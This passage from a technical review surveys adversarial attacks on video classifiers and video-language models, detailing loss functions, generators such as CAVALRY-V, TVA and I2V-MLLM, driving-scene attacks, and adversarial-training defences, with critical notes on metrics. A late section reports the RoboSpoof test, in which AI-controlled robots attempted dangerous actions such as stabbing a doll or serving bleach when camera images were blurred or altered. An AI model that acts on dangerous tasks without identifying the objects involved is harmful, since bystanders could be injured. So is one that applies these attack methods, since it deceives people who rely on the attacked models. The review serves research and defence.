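temporal loss = Σⱼ cos( φ(x + δₙ), φ(x + δₙ₊ⱼ) ), for j = −2, −1, 1, 2

As in I2V, φ(x) is the list of features from a middle layer of the image network, and the adversarial loss moves them away from their original values. Each ηₖ is random noise of at most ε added to the original, and the loss uses four such noisy copies. Kim and colleagues added the noise to keep the pattern from overfitting to the training photographs.

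The temporal loss adds neighbouring pattern frames to the same photograph to make a short, motionless "video", then makes the features of those frames as different from each other as possible. In real clips, by contrast, an image network usually extracts nearly the same features from neighbouring frames.

To see what the temporal loss adds, suppose the clean photograph has three features, (1, 0, 0), and two neighbouring pattern frames both change them to (0, 1, 0). Both altered frames have a cosine of 0 with the clean features, so the adversarial loss can't fall any further. But their features are identical, so a video network would receive a steady picture of something else. If the second pattern frame produces (0, 0, 1) instead, the temporal loss also falls to 0, and the apparent content changes from one frame to the next.

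Kim and colleagues describe their method as the first image-to-video attack to consider time, but Wang and colleagues had used a similar loss term in their own attack, also published in 2023. Wang and colleagues gave that term very little weight, whereas Kim and colleagues weight their two losses equally.

The attacker repeats the 32 frames to cover a longer clip. Starting the pattern up to eight frames late made no consistent difference to the success rate. This makes sense because each pattern frame was trained on unrelated photographs, so nothing ties it to a particular moment in a clip. The pattern therefore largely avoids the alignment problem that Li and colleagues had to train against.

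Training also takes little compute. Each update needs features for nine pictures (four noisy originals, the altered photograph and four neighbours), so one run through 10,000 photographs takes about 90,000 passes through the image network. I2V needs about the same number for 47 clips.

### How well a fixed pattern works

Kim and colleagues tested the pattern on the same six designs that I2V was tested on, with ε = 16. For comparison, they made a universal version of I2V by optimising one perturbation on many pictures. With ResNet-101 and ImageNet photographs, their pattern reached an average success rate of 79.31% on Kinetics-400, compared with 65.90% for universal I2V. On UCF-101 the rates were 51.96% and 30.48%.

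These rates probably include clips that the models misclassify even without an attack. Kim and colleagues count every misclassified clip as a success and don't mention removing those that a model already got wrong. The weakest patterns in their UCF-101 test had success rates between 5% and 9% against the 101-layer TPN, which misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered clips. On Kinetics-400 the six models average 71.4% accuracy, so unaltered clips would give an average success rate of nearly 29%.

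The table shows estimated success rates without those clips, assuming the attack never corrects an existing mistake. The last column shows the rates Wei and colleagues measured for ordinary I2V with the same image network, counting only clips that the models originally got right.

| Dataset | Universal I2V, reported | Universal I2V, estimated | Kim and colleagues, reported | Kim and colleagues, estimated | I2V computed for each clip |
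|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 65.9% | 52% | 79.3% | 71% | 75.0% |
| UCF-101 | 30.5% | 23% | 52.0% | 47% | 62.0% |

Making I2V universal seems to reduce its success greatly, by more than half on UCF-101. The pattern from Kim and colleagues recovers most of the loss on Kinetics-400 and a little over half of it on UCF-101. The comparison is approximate because the two groups used different clips, which also differed in length on Kinetics-400.

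The fixed pattern also beat universal patterns computed on video networks. The best of those, made with temporal translation on the 101-layer SlowFast, averaged 70.9% on Kinetics-400. Without the two SlowFast targets, its average was 62.7%, compared with 78.7% for the pattern made from photographs. Training on frames from UCF-101 instead of ImageNet photographs hardly changed the result (79.2% on Kinetics-400 and 51.1% on UCF-101), so having video did not help the attacker here.

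The choice of image network mattered more. On Kinetics-400, the method beat universal I2V by 21 percentage points with VGG-16 but by only five with SqueezeNet. Some figures for older methods in this comparison look like copying errors. For two of the three image networks, random resizing and spatial shifts have almost identical rates against all four SlowFast and TPN targets, which is very unlikely for two different attacks.

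Kim and colleagues compared two versions that needed the same amount of computation. One used six noisy originals and no temporal loss, while the other used four noisy originals and two neighbouring frames. The version with neighbouring frames did much better, so the gain from using them doesn't come just from extra computation.

On UCF-101, repeating only two of the 32 pattern frames worked about as well as using all of them, which complicates the explanation. When two patterns alternate, a pathway that samples every 16th frame always gets the same one, so its perturbation doesn't change over time. Kim and colleagues did not test a single repeated frame, which would have shown how much the alternation matters.

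### Networks that output perturbations

Li and colleagues' generator produces a pattern that doesn't depend on the clip. A generator can also take the frame itself as input and output a perturbation of the same size:

δ = clip( G(x) )

Here G is the generator, and clipping keeps every value within the budget ε, as in BIM. The program adds δ to the frame, passes the result through a surrogate with fixed weights, and computes a loss, which can be the same as in I2V. I2V uses the gradient to change the pixels of one frame, while generator training uses it to change the weights of G, which are then used for every later frame.

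The generator uses one set of weights for all the training pictures, so it has to learn changes that disrupt many of them, such as altering the textures a network relies on. These changes are more likely to work on new pictures than changes fitted to each picture separately. They may still fail to transfer to other models, because a generator trained against only one surrogate can learn that surrogate's quirks.

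*GCMA* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to attacks that transfer from images to video. According to *ReToMe-VA* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper by an overlapping team, GCMA trains perturbation generators on ImageNet that can fool models trained on video. To narrow the gap between photographs and video, it adds a random motion module and a loss on intermediate features that encourages consistency over time. This loss does roughly the opposite of what Kim and colleagues (2023) did. *A temporal-aware generative network for cross-modal video universal adversarial perturbation generation* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) continues this line of work with a generator for universal video perturbations.

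### Borrowing an image generator

Gao and colleagues' own attack, ReToMe-VA, uses Stable Diffusion, a network trained to create pictures by removing noise step by step. It again requires optimisation on every clip, but its results are some of the clearest evidence on transfer between convolutional networks and transformers.

The attack encodes each frame in the compressed form that Stable Diffusion uses and moves it five steps (out of 20) toward noise. At each step of removing the noise, it adjusts the compressed frame to raise a surrogate video model's loss on the correct label. The number of adjustments grows from four at the first step to 12 at the last, 40 in total. Early steps settle a picture's layout and later steps settle its details, so most of the adjustments affect details. The attack also merges similar patches from different frames while processing them, so that an object changes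 in the same way throughout the clip.

Gao and colleagues set no fixed limit on how much a pixel can change. They measure visual quality instead, and their videos scored better than those from temporal translation on two standard measures of difference from the originals. They tested 400 Kinetics-400 clips that all the models originally classified correctly. The table averages some of their results; the convolutional targets are the 50-layer and 101-layer versions of TPN and of SlowFast's slow pathway.

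| Surrogate and targets | Temporal translation | ReToMe-VA |
|---|---|---|
| 50-layer slow pathway to four transformers | 6.6% | 32.6% |
| Motionformer (a transformer) to three other transformers | 69.3% | 82.0% |
| Motionformer to four convolutional networks | 11.1% | 43.4% |

Temporal translation transferred well between transformers but very poorly between the two kinds of design. ReToMe-VA did much better across designs but still failed on more than half of the clips. Part of its advantage may come from having no limit on how much it can change each pixel. Another diffusion-based attack, originally designed for images, reached a 27% success rate from the slow pathway to the same four transformers, although its changes were easier to see.

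### A generator for video-language models

*CAVALRY-V* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended trained generators to video-language models, which answer questions about a video in text. The surrogate is the smallest version of one such model, InternVL-2.5, with one billion parameters. The generator is a U-Net, a network that shrinks a picture and then builds it back up to full size. Training changes only the generator's weights and maximises a weighted sum of three terms.

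The semantic term is the average of −log P over the words (more exactly, word fragments) of the correct answer, where P is the probability the surrogate assigns to each word given the altered video, the question and the earlier words of the answer. If the correct answer has two words with probabilities of 90% and 80%, the term is (0.11 + 0.22)/2 ≈ 0.16. If the perturbation lowers the first probability to 30%, the term rises to (1.20 + 0.22)/2 ≈ 0.71.

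The visual term is the squared distance between the clean and altered features in the surrogate's image encoder. The third term is the same distance in a separate ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Such a network's features change more smoothly, and Zhang and colleagues expected this to help the perturbations transfer.

In the first of two training stages, the generator learns from LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images. Every image is paired with the same instruction, "Describe what you see in this image", and its caption is the correct answer. This stage took 1.4 million steps of 64 images each, or about 90 million images in total, on eight data-centre GPUs.

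The second stage starts with 20 passes through a set of conversations about pictures, which contain more varied questions. It ends with frames from real videos, with each batch containing frames from one video and the same question and answer. This is supposed to make the perturbations coherent over time, but the loss has no term that compares frames. Adding the second stage improved the attack on every model tested.

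Once trained, the generator can process up to 300 frames in one pass and a video of several minutes within seconds. Zhang and colleagues released its weights, so other attackers can use it without training their own.

### Small drops in benchmark scores

The targets were five open models, most with about seven or eight billion parameters, and two commercial ones. The papers discussed so far count wrong labels, but a free-form answer can be partly right. Zhang and colleagues therefore used MMBench-Video, a benchmark of videos 30 seconds to six minutes long, and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers from 0 to 3. The perturbation budget was again 16.

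The table compares the attack with GCMA and X-Transfer, a universal pattern made for models that combine pictures and text. Lower scores mean a more successful attack.

| Target | No attack | GCMA | X-Transfer | CAVALRY-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5 8B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.63 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.45 | 1.43 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| Aria | 1.60 | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
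| LLaVA-Video 7B | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.59 | 1.48 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.88 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 1.70 |

CAVALRY-V had the largest effect on every model, but it lowered the scores by only about 10% on average. The paper's headline improvement of 22.8% compares the size of these drops with those from the best competing attack on each model. Summed over the seven models, the drops were 1.13 points for CAVALRY-V and 0.92 for the best competitors. The average advantage is 0.03 points per model on a three-point scale.

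X-Transfer adds the same universal pattern to every frame and needs no computation for a new video, yet it caused a surprisingly large total drop of 0.89 points, nearly four-fifths of CAVALRY-V's. GCMA's smaller total drop of 0.28 points is unsurprising, since GCMA was designed to fool classifiers, while CAVALRY-V was trained on a model of the same kind as its targets.

The comparison doesn't include uniform random noise. Noise of this strength might lower the scores somewhat by itself, so it isn't clear how much of the 10% comes from the training. Scores without any video would also help, because some questions don't require it. In one example, the attack made a model mistake a Mercedes-Benz for a Fiat, but the model still explained non-Newtonian fluids correctly, probably from general knowledge. If many questions are like that, even a perfect attack couldn't lower the score to zero.

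The evidence on commercial models is weaker. The paper's abstract names GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, but the tests used the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their scores on questions about hallucination are all multiples of 0.25, which suggests there were only about four such questions, far fewer than for the open models. With so few questions, the attack's lead over the next best attack, 0.01 points on GPT-4.1 Mini and 0.02 on Gemini, means very little. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models with much more capable ones, so these results don't show how well the attack would work on current systems.

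The same generator also works on single images. On MME, an image benchmark, it had the largest effect on six of the seven models and lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 2,122 to 1,900. X-Transfer did slightly better on the seventh, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Do the perturbations follow the motion?

Zhang and colleagues also measured whether the perturbation moves along with the objects in the video:

consistency = 1 − |W(δₜ₋₁) − δₜ| / |δₜ|

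W shifts the previous frame's perturbation to follow the motion between the two frames, and |δ| is the perturbation's length, as in the cosine formula. A perturbation that follows the motion perfectly scores 1. CAVALRY-V scored 0.84, uniform noise −0.53, the image-based generator AnyAttack −4.07 and GCMA −5.99.

The score for noise is about right, since two independent patterns of equal strength should give roughly 1 − √2 ≈ −0.4. The scores for AnyAttack and GCMA are strange because they fall below −1. Two perturbations of equal strength can't differ by more than twice that strength, so scores this low shouldn't occur unless the strength varies greatly between frames. Unless those values are explained, the comparison isn't good evidence that CAVALRY-V is much more coherent than other generators.

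CAVALRY-V's own score is easier to believe, but the special batches of video frames may not explain it. Neighbouring frames look alike, and a network that processes each frame separately will often give similar outputs for similar inputs. Measuring consistency after the first stage of training would have shown whether the video frames made a difference.

### One pattern for pictures and one word for captions

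*One Perturbation is Enough* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presents C-PGC, a counterpart for models that connect still images with text. Fang and colleagues first tried existing universal attacks on such models and got poor results, which they attribute to the attacks ignoring the text. Their generator starts from fixed random noise and also takes in the features of a caption during training.

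The attack trains a single pattern to add to every picture, changing each pixel value by at most 12 out of 255. Training reverses the way models such as CLIP learn to match pictures with captions, pushing matching pairs apart and pulling mismatched ones together. A second loss moves the altered picture's features away from those of the original.

A matching generator for text produces a universal replacement word, and the attack may change only one word per sentence. The attacker must be able to edit the text as well as the picture, which isn't possible when users type their own questions. Fang and colleagues report that the attack also transfers to larger models that answer in text, including LLaVA and Qwen-VL.

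## Attacks on video foundation models and video-language models

Training a large video model costs more than most developers can spend, so many build on a published one. A video foundation model such as VideoMAE learns from broad data and turns a clip into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise its content. A developer can add a small network, called a head, to this encoder for a particular task, or connect the encoder to a language model to make a video-language model. An attacker can download the same encoder and so have a copy of part of the target, which puts the attack somewhere between a white-box attack and a transfer attack.

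Text output makes an attack's success difficult to measure because a model can describe one scene correctly in many ways. Researchers have to decide when a changed answer counts as an error, and some of the highest success rates in this area depend heavily on that decision.

Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, attribute part of these models' weakness to their encoders, because misleading features from a fooled encoder pass to every later component. Of the 65 studies their survey compares in detail, only four specifically targeted video.

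### Attacking the encoder instead of the task

In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues presented the Transferable Video Attack (TVA). The attacker has the published encoder but knows nothing about the target's task, its head or the data the developer used.

TVA changes the pixels to maximise the sum of three losses, all computed from the encoder's embeddings. One loss is the sum of the absolute differences between zₜ, the embedding of frame t in the clean clip, and z′ₜ, its embedding in the altered clip.

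The contrastive loss also takes the other frames into account. For a clean frame i, it measures how well that frame's own altered version matches it, relative to all the altered frames:

cᵢ = −log [ exp(zᵢ · z′ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · z′ⱼ / τ) ]

The product zᵢ · z′ᵢ is large when the two embeddings point the same way, and a small τ exaggerates the differences between frames. TVA also computes the loss in the opposite direction, comparing each altered frame with all the clean ones, and averages the two losses.

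For a clip of two frames with clean embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and with τ = 0.1, the loss is almost zero before the attack because each frame matches itself far better than it matches the other. If the attack swaps the two embeddings, the loss rises to 10. Because the attack maximises this loss, it must drive each frame's embedding away from its own clean embedding and toward those of other frames, although Lu and colleagues describe the loss as aligning clean and altered embeddings.

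The temporal consistency loss is the average of 1 − cos(z′ₜ, z′ₜ₊₁) over pairs of neighbouring frames, so maximising it makes their embeddings differ. It is similar to the temporal loss of Kim and colleagues, but here the attacker computes it on real clips.

Lu and colleagues argue that the contrastive loss needs both directions because the two have different gradients. In their derivation, the clean-to-altered direction only moves an altered frame relative to its own clean embedding, while the altered-to-clean direction also moves it toward other clean frames. The derivation omits the terms that arise because each altered frame also appears in the denominator of every other clean frame's loss. Those terms move it toward the other clean frames as well, so the two gradients have the same form and differ only in how they weight the frames. In the experiments, the two-way loss still did more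 damage than the clean-to-altered direction alone.

### What fine-tuning does to the gradient

Developers can freeze a published encoder and train only the head, or fine-tune the encoder too. Fine-tuning the encoder should make the attack harder, because the attacker's copy no longer matches the target's.

To see why, suppose an encoder has two layers with one input and one output each, and slopes of 2 and 0.5. The gradient is the product of the slopes, 1, so an attacker who wants a higher output raises the input. If fine-tuning changes the second slope from 0.5 to −0.2, the product becomes −0.4, and raising the input now lowers the output. The general version compares two products over all m layers:

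attacker's gradient: ∇L · ∇f₁ · ∇f₂ · … · ∇fₘ

target's gradient: ∇L · (∇f₁ + ∇h₁) · (∇f₂ + ∇h₂) · … · (∇fₘ + ∇hₘ)

Here fᵢ is layer i of the published encoder and hᵢ is the change that fine-tuning makes to it. If the encoder is frozen, every hᵢ is zero and the attacker lacks only the head's gradient.

Lu and colleagues present this as a theorem. It follows directly from the chain rule and holds for any network, but it does not bound the size of the mismatch. It also gives no reason to expect a contrastive loss to reduce the mismatch, so that part of the argument depends on the experiments.

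### Frozen and fine-tuned targets

The experiments cover 24 tasks: temporal action detection, 20 tasks from the benchmark MVBench and three from SEEDBench. Only one target, the detector AdaTAD, had a fine-tuned encoder. The others used frozen encoders, so the study provides much more evidence about those.

In temporal action detection, a system has to find when each action in a long video starts and ends. The usual score is mean average precision, which is 100% for a perfect system. The attacker used VideoMAE with ε = 8 and took only four steps. These are the scores on the THUMOS14 dataset:

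| Attack | ActionFormer (frozen) | TriDet (frozen) | DyFaDet (frozen) | AdaTAD (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 49.9% | 49.9% | 53.2% |
| BIM | 7.6% | 6.9% | 8.3% | 21.1% |
| Momentum | 6.7% | 6.8% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| TVA with momentum | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 4.1% |

Fine-tuning gave some protection. Under the momentum attack, the fine-tuned AdaTAD kept 36% of its original score, while the frozen detectors kept about 14%. TVA removed most of that protection and left AdaTAD with 8%. But AdaTAD is only one system, and it also differs from the others in design. Its developers trained relatively few weights to adapt the encoder, so an encoder retrained in full may be harder to attack.

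The BIM and momentum attacks in this table already maximise the distance between embeddings, so TVA's advantage comes from its other two losses, contrastive and temporal, and nearly all of it from the contrastive loss. Adding only the contrastive loss to the momentum attack lowered the four detectors' average score from 9.9% to 1.4%. Adding only the temporal loss lowered it to 9.1%, and adding both lowered it to 1.2%.

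For video-language models, Lu and colleagues measured the share of correct answers that the attack turned into wrong ones. The attacker always had access to part of the target model, and the budget was again 8.

| Component attacked | Target | Benchmark | BIM | Momentum | TVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanguageBind | Video-LLaVA | MVBench | 29.5% | 25.8% | 42.1% |
| LanguageBind | Video-LLaVA | SEEDBench | 33.3% | 3.8% | 53.9% |
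| Q-Former | VideoChat2 | SEEDBench | 45.3% | 47.0% | 48.4% |
| SigLIP | LLaVA-NeXT | MVBench | 33.7% | 51.5% | 52.8% |
| SigLIP | LLaVA-NeXT | SEEDBench | 36.9% | 59.1% | 61.4% |

TVA had a large lead only against Video-LLaVA, where the momentum attack did suspiciously badly. On SEEDBench's action prediction questions, momentum changed none of Video-LLaVA's correct answers, although it changed 38% of them on the MVBench task of the same name. Against the other two models, the old momentum attack, aimed at the right encoder, did almost as well as TVA. It trailed by one to two points, too little to mean much with 100 videos per SEEDBench task. X-Transfer, the universal pattern that also did well in the CAVALRY-V comparison, reached only 32% against LLaVA-NeXT on SEEDBench.

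Success also varied greatly by task. Against Video-LLaVA, TVA changed 79% of the correct answers about fine-grained actions and 68% about interactions with objects, but only 13% about whether an object was present and 8% about first-person navigation. Video-LLaVA may have been guessing on the tasks where the attack had little effect, since the questions are multiple-choice and a model can get some right without using the video.

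### An image-language model as surrogate

An attacker who doesn't know which encoder the target uses needs a perturbation that transfers. Huang and colleagues extended the I2V attack on classifiers to this case as I2V-MLLM. Its surrogate is a model that answers questions about still images, usually BLIP-2. BLIP-2 has an image encoder, a language model, and a connecting network called the Q-Former, which converts image features into a form the language model can use and matches them with text.

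The attack takes 50 steps to lower a sum of cosine similarities, with ε = 16. This moves the image encoder's features, averaged across frames and across the patches of each frame, away from their clean values. The attack does the same to the Q-Former's output, and also moves that output away from a caption of the clip. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, writes the caption from a question and its correct answer, so "What is the man doing?" and "eat" become "The man is eating". The attacker hardly needs the answer, since using the question instead of the caption lowered the average success rate by only one point.

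The targets were four open models, each built around the same seven-billion-parameter language model. The table shows the success rates of plain I2V, I2V-MLLM and a white-box attack on every frame the target used, followed by the target's accuracy before and after I2V-MLLM. MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA are collections of questions about short videos.

| Target and dataset | I2V | I2V-MLLM | White-box | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under I2V-MLLM |
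|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi, MSVD-QA | 32.2% | 48.4% | 56.3% | 60.9% | 34.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, MSVD-QA | 33.4% | 45.5% | 52.5% | 49.0% | 29.3% |
| VideoChat, MSVD-QA | 41.1% | 63.1% | 68.9% | 60.2% | 26.1% |
| Video-LLaMA, MSVD-QA | 36.5% | 74.9% | 64.1% | 53.8% | 17.1% |
| Chat-UniVi, MSRVTT-QA | 30.1% | 47.9% | 52.2% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, MSRVTT-QA | 35.6% | 53.8% | 65.9% | 29.2% | 19.3% |
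| VideoChat, MSRVTT-QA | 18.8% | 62.4% | 63.5% | 38.9% | 18.7% |
| Video-LLaMA, MSRVTT-QA | 36.2% | 79.0% | 64.1% | 31.4% | 10.7% |

I2V-MLLM came close to the white-box attack on most targets and beat it on Video-LLaMA. An attacker with full access could also run the transfer attack, so the white-box figures are not an upper bound on the damage such an attacker could do.

The attack was most effective against VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, the two targets whose developers started from BLIP-2's image encoder and Q-Former. Huang and colleagues tracked how the features of BLIP-2 and each target changed during the attack, and for these two models the correlation was exactly 1. As with TVA, the attacker probably already had part of the target model.

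Surrogates with a Q-Former did better than LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl, which don't have one. To explain their choice of surrogate, Huang and colleagues credit the Q-Former's matching of pictures with text. But shared components better explain why the average advantage on MSVD-QA was 14 points against Video-LLaMA, eight against VideoChat, and only about three each against Chat-UniVi and LLaVA-NeXT-Video. The results for those last two, between 46% and 54%, are therefore a better guide to how well the attack works on an unfamiliar model.

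### Frames that the target never uses

Video-language models usually take only a few frames from a video. They may select frames at even intervals, at scene changes or by a learned measure of importance, as Zhang and colleagues noted in their work on CAVALRY-V. An attack that alters only certain key frames can miss those the target model selects.

Huang and colleagues tested FMM, an earlier white-box attack that alters the frames with the most motion, on Video-LLaMA, which used eight frames per video. When FMM altered 10% of a video's frames, an average of 1.4 of those eight contained a perturbation, and the attack succeeded 23% of the time. Altering half of the frames raised the average to 4.0 and the success rate to 34%, and altering all of them raised the success rate to 64%. Altering a random half of the frames would also perturb four of the eight on average, so at that level, choosing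 frames by motion did not increase the number of perturbed frames the model used.

I2V-MLLM computes perturbations for 30% of the frames, called key frames, which are spread evenly through the video. It then adds each perturbation to the frames that follow until the next key frame. On MSVD-QA, this raised the average success rate from 33% to 58%. Two more elaborate methods were less successful. Blending gradually from one key frame's perturbation to the next gave 53%, and shifting each perturbation to follow the motion in the picture gave 43%. Huang and colleagues suggest that blending dilutes the perturbation and shifting distorts it.

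Copying may also help because many of these models average features across frames. If the features of eight frames each shift by one unit in the same direction, their average also shifts by one unit, but if the directions are unrelated, it shifts by only about 1/√8 ≈ 0.35. *VidDoS* (2026), a paper on making video-language models produce needlessly long answers, gives a similar explanation for its finding that older attacks designed for images barely changed the length of the answers. If this explanation is right, making neighbouring frames differ, as TVA's temporal loss does, could even weaken an attack on a model that averages features across frames.

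However, missing the right frames only partly explains why attacks fail to transfer. When Huang and colleagues copied perturbations computed on Video-LLaMA across the whole video, the success rate rose from 12% to 15% against Chat-UniVi, from 25% to 32% against LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 15% to 18% against VideoChat. These rates were still far below I2V-MLLM's.

### When a changed answer counts as a success

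In these tests, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer matched the reference. The success rate is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. It doesn't count wrong answers that became right, an omission that matters a lot when a model's answers are unstable.

FMM's success rate against Video-LLaMA is misleading. With perturbations computed on Chat-UniVi, FMM made Video-LLaMA fail on 32.5% of the MSRVTT-QA questions it had answered correctly, but Video-LLaMA's accuracy rose slightly, from 31.4% to 32.0%, because about as many wrong answers became correct. I2V's 18.8% success rate against VideoChat is also misleading, because VideoChat's accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

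I2V-MLLM's success rate of 79.0% against Video-LLaMA should therefore be compared with about 32% for an attack that did no overall harm. The drop in accuracy is a safer measure, and it is still large. Video-LLaMA lost two-thirds of its accuracy on MSRVTT-QA, while Chat-UniVi lost 28%.

Small changes to a question's wording can also make these models answer incorrectly. Huang and colleagues used a text attack that changed one character in each question, chosen to do as much damage as possible. On average, this alone turned 37% of the correct answers on MSVD-QA into wrong ones, and combining it with I2V-MLLM raised the rate to 76%.

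Describing a whole video is a harder test for a model than answering a specific question about it, because the prompt gives no hint about the answer. Huang and colleagues asked the models to caption the videos they had altered for question answering, and GPT-4o-mini scored the captions from 0 to 100. The perturbations disrupted the captions as well as the answers, lowering the average score from 52 to 4 for Video-LLaMA and from 54 to 7 for VideoChat. The score fell less for the two models that don't share BLIP-2's components, from 60 to 22 for Chat-UniVi and from 62 to 38 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video.

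### Describing a driving scene

*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, October 2026) reports even higher success rates, measured differently, for attacks on models that describe what is happening in videos from a car's camera.

The attack starts with captions from Gemini 2.5 and Video-LLaVA. It keeps the three that best match the video and picks the 60 frames closest to them in meaning. An object detector draws boxes around objects such as cars and pedestrians, and the attack alters only the pixels inside the boxes to move each frame's features away from the captions. The surrogate at this stage is TCL, a model that matches images with text, and the perturbation budget is 32, twice the usual.

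The motion stage then uses the video encoder LanguageBind, with a budget of 16. It alters the areas where the boxes change between neighbouring frames, to make the features of those frames less alike. The published algorithm is unclear about whether this second budget applies to the original frame or to the already altered one. If it applies to the altered frame, a pixel value could change by up to 48.

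The attack counts as successful if the descriptions before and after it have a word overlap below 0.5. Word overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both descriptions, divided by the number that appear in either. The table shows success rates on 800 videos from the driving dataset BDD100K. PGD is an iterative attack similar to BIM. Dolphins is a model fine-tuned for driving.

| Attack | Video-LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | Dolphins |
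|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 25.2% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| PGD | 47.2% | 44.8% | 36.2% |
| Object stage only | 32.6% | 45.0% | 46.9% |
| Object and motion stages | 71.0% | 84.2% | 46.2% |

On 85 scenes from another dataset, nuScenes, the full attack reached 83.0%, 96.5% and 47.1%.

Word overlap is a poor measure of meaning. "The car is driving down a street" and "A vehicle drives along the road" have only two of their 11 distinct words in common, an overlap of 0.18, so this harmless rewording would count as a successful attack. "The light is red and the car stops" and "The light is green and the car stops" share six of eight, or 0.75, so an attack that caused this dangerous mistake would count as a failure.

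Bin Jahlan and colleagues asked each model to describe the clean video only once, so they don't show how much its wording varies between runs. Based on the FGSM results, this variation probably changes at most about a quarter of Video-LLaVA's descriptions and a third of Qwen2.5-VL's. The full attack must therefore be changing many descriptions itself, but the measure can't show how many became wrong.

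The gain from the motion stage is also hard to interpret. Bin Jahlan and colleagues attribute it to the loss of coherence between frames, but this stage also adds a second surrogate and more perturbation. The similarity between the altered and original frames fell from 0.93 to 0.82 (1 means identical). The second surrogate, LanguageBind, helps especially against Video-LLaVA because it is that model's own encoder, so the result for Qwen2.5-VL is better evidence of transfer.

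The motion stage made no difference to Dolphins on BDD100K. Bin Jahlan and colleagues suggest that specialising in driving makes a model more robust. Another possibility is that Dolphins uses the same phrases for most driving scenes, which would keep word overlap high even when the description is wrong.

### Commercial and frontier models

Lu and colleagues also tried TVA on two commercial models, using SigLIP as the surrogate and doubling the budget to 16. The attack changed 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers about actions and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's. They report no results for random noise or older attacks on these models, so some of these changes may reflect unstable answers, as with Video-LLaMA.

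A later attack, VISTA, worked on more capable models. It uses a model's own answers to find the visual regions where a perturbation would do the most damage. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report success rates of up to 97% across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a typical change of no more than about eight levels out of 255. One version uses an open model and never queries the target, while the other does query the target, so the 97% may not come from a pure transfer attack.

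The RoboSpoof test covered models of late 2026, but it used crude distortion instead of optimised perturbations. Antipov (2026) reported on it in November in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* ("One blurry spot on the camera, and the AI robot grabs a knife"). Researchers let five models control a real two-armed robot using pictures from three cameras. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers asked for five dangerous actions that the models should always refuse, such as stabbing an object that was really a baby doll, or serving someone a drink from a bottle labelled as bleach.

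The models attempted the task in 81 of 300 trials (27%) with clear pictures, 263 of 300 (88%) when the researchers blurred every picture, and 291 of 300 (97%) when they replaced the dangerous objects in the pictures with harmless ones, such as an apple in place of the doll. The containers were empty and the socket had no power. A separate AI model judged whether each robot had attempted the task.

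Neither kind of distortion is an adversarial example in the usual sense, because a person would also be fooled by the picture of an apple and might not recognise the doll in a badly blurred picture. The blurring test shows that the models often act without having identified what is in front of them, which is more a failure of caution than of recognition. Gemini 4 Argon was more cautious. Antipov reported that it attempted the task in 45% of the blurred trials, compared with 97% to 100% for the other four models.

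## Defences and ordinary processing that weaken the attacks

A developer can train a model to resist altered videos, change every video before classifying it, or try to detect the altered ones. Several of these defences work well but fail when the attacker takes them into account. Videos also go through compression, resizing and sometimes filming before a model receives them, which can unintentionally weaken an attack.

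### Training on altered videos

Adversarial training attacks each batch of training clips and then teaches the model the correct labels for the altered clips. It looks for

the weights θ that minimise the average of max J(f(x + δ; θ), y), where the maximum is over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because of the inner maximum. Ordinary training takes one gradient calculation per batch. Adding a ten-step attack raises that to eleven, each covering every frame of every clip. A one-step attack raises it to only two, but the model may then learn to resist only one-step attacks.

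In *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to make adversarial training work with a single attack step. Their method, VFAT-WS, blurs each clip to separate coarse content from fine detail, then moves the fine detail to different frames before computing the attack. This discourages the model from relying on fine detail, where adversarial noise tends to be strongest. An extra loss term penalises different predictions for weakly and strongly altered versions of a clip.

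The table shows accuracy on UCF-101. AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong attacks, here with ε = 16.

| Model and training | Unaltered clips | AutoAttack | Temporal translation | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18, ordinary | 51.1% | 0.8% | 5.6% | not reported |
| 3D ResNet-18, multi-step attacks | 42.5% | 24.5% | 33.7% | 102 min |
| 3D ResNet-18, VFAT-WS | 44.5% | 31.3% | 40.3% | 40 min |
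| Video Swin, ordinary | 59.9% | 2.0% | 10.1% | not reported |
| Video Swin, multi-step attacks | 40.2% | 22.1% | 38.6% | 372 min |
| Video Swin, VFAT-WS | 61.7% | 37.3% | 41.3% | 115 min |

Adversarial training clearly helps, particularly against temporal translation. Wang and colleagues probably computed that attack on the target model itself, since it cut the ordinary ResNet's accuracy to 5.6%. A version transferred from another model would probably do less damage.

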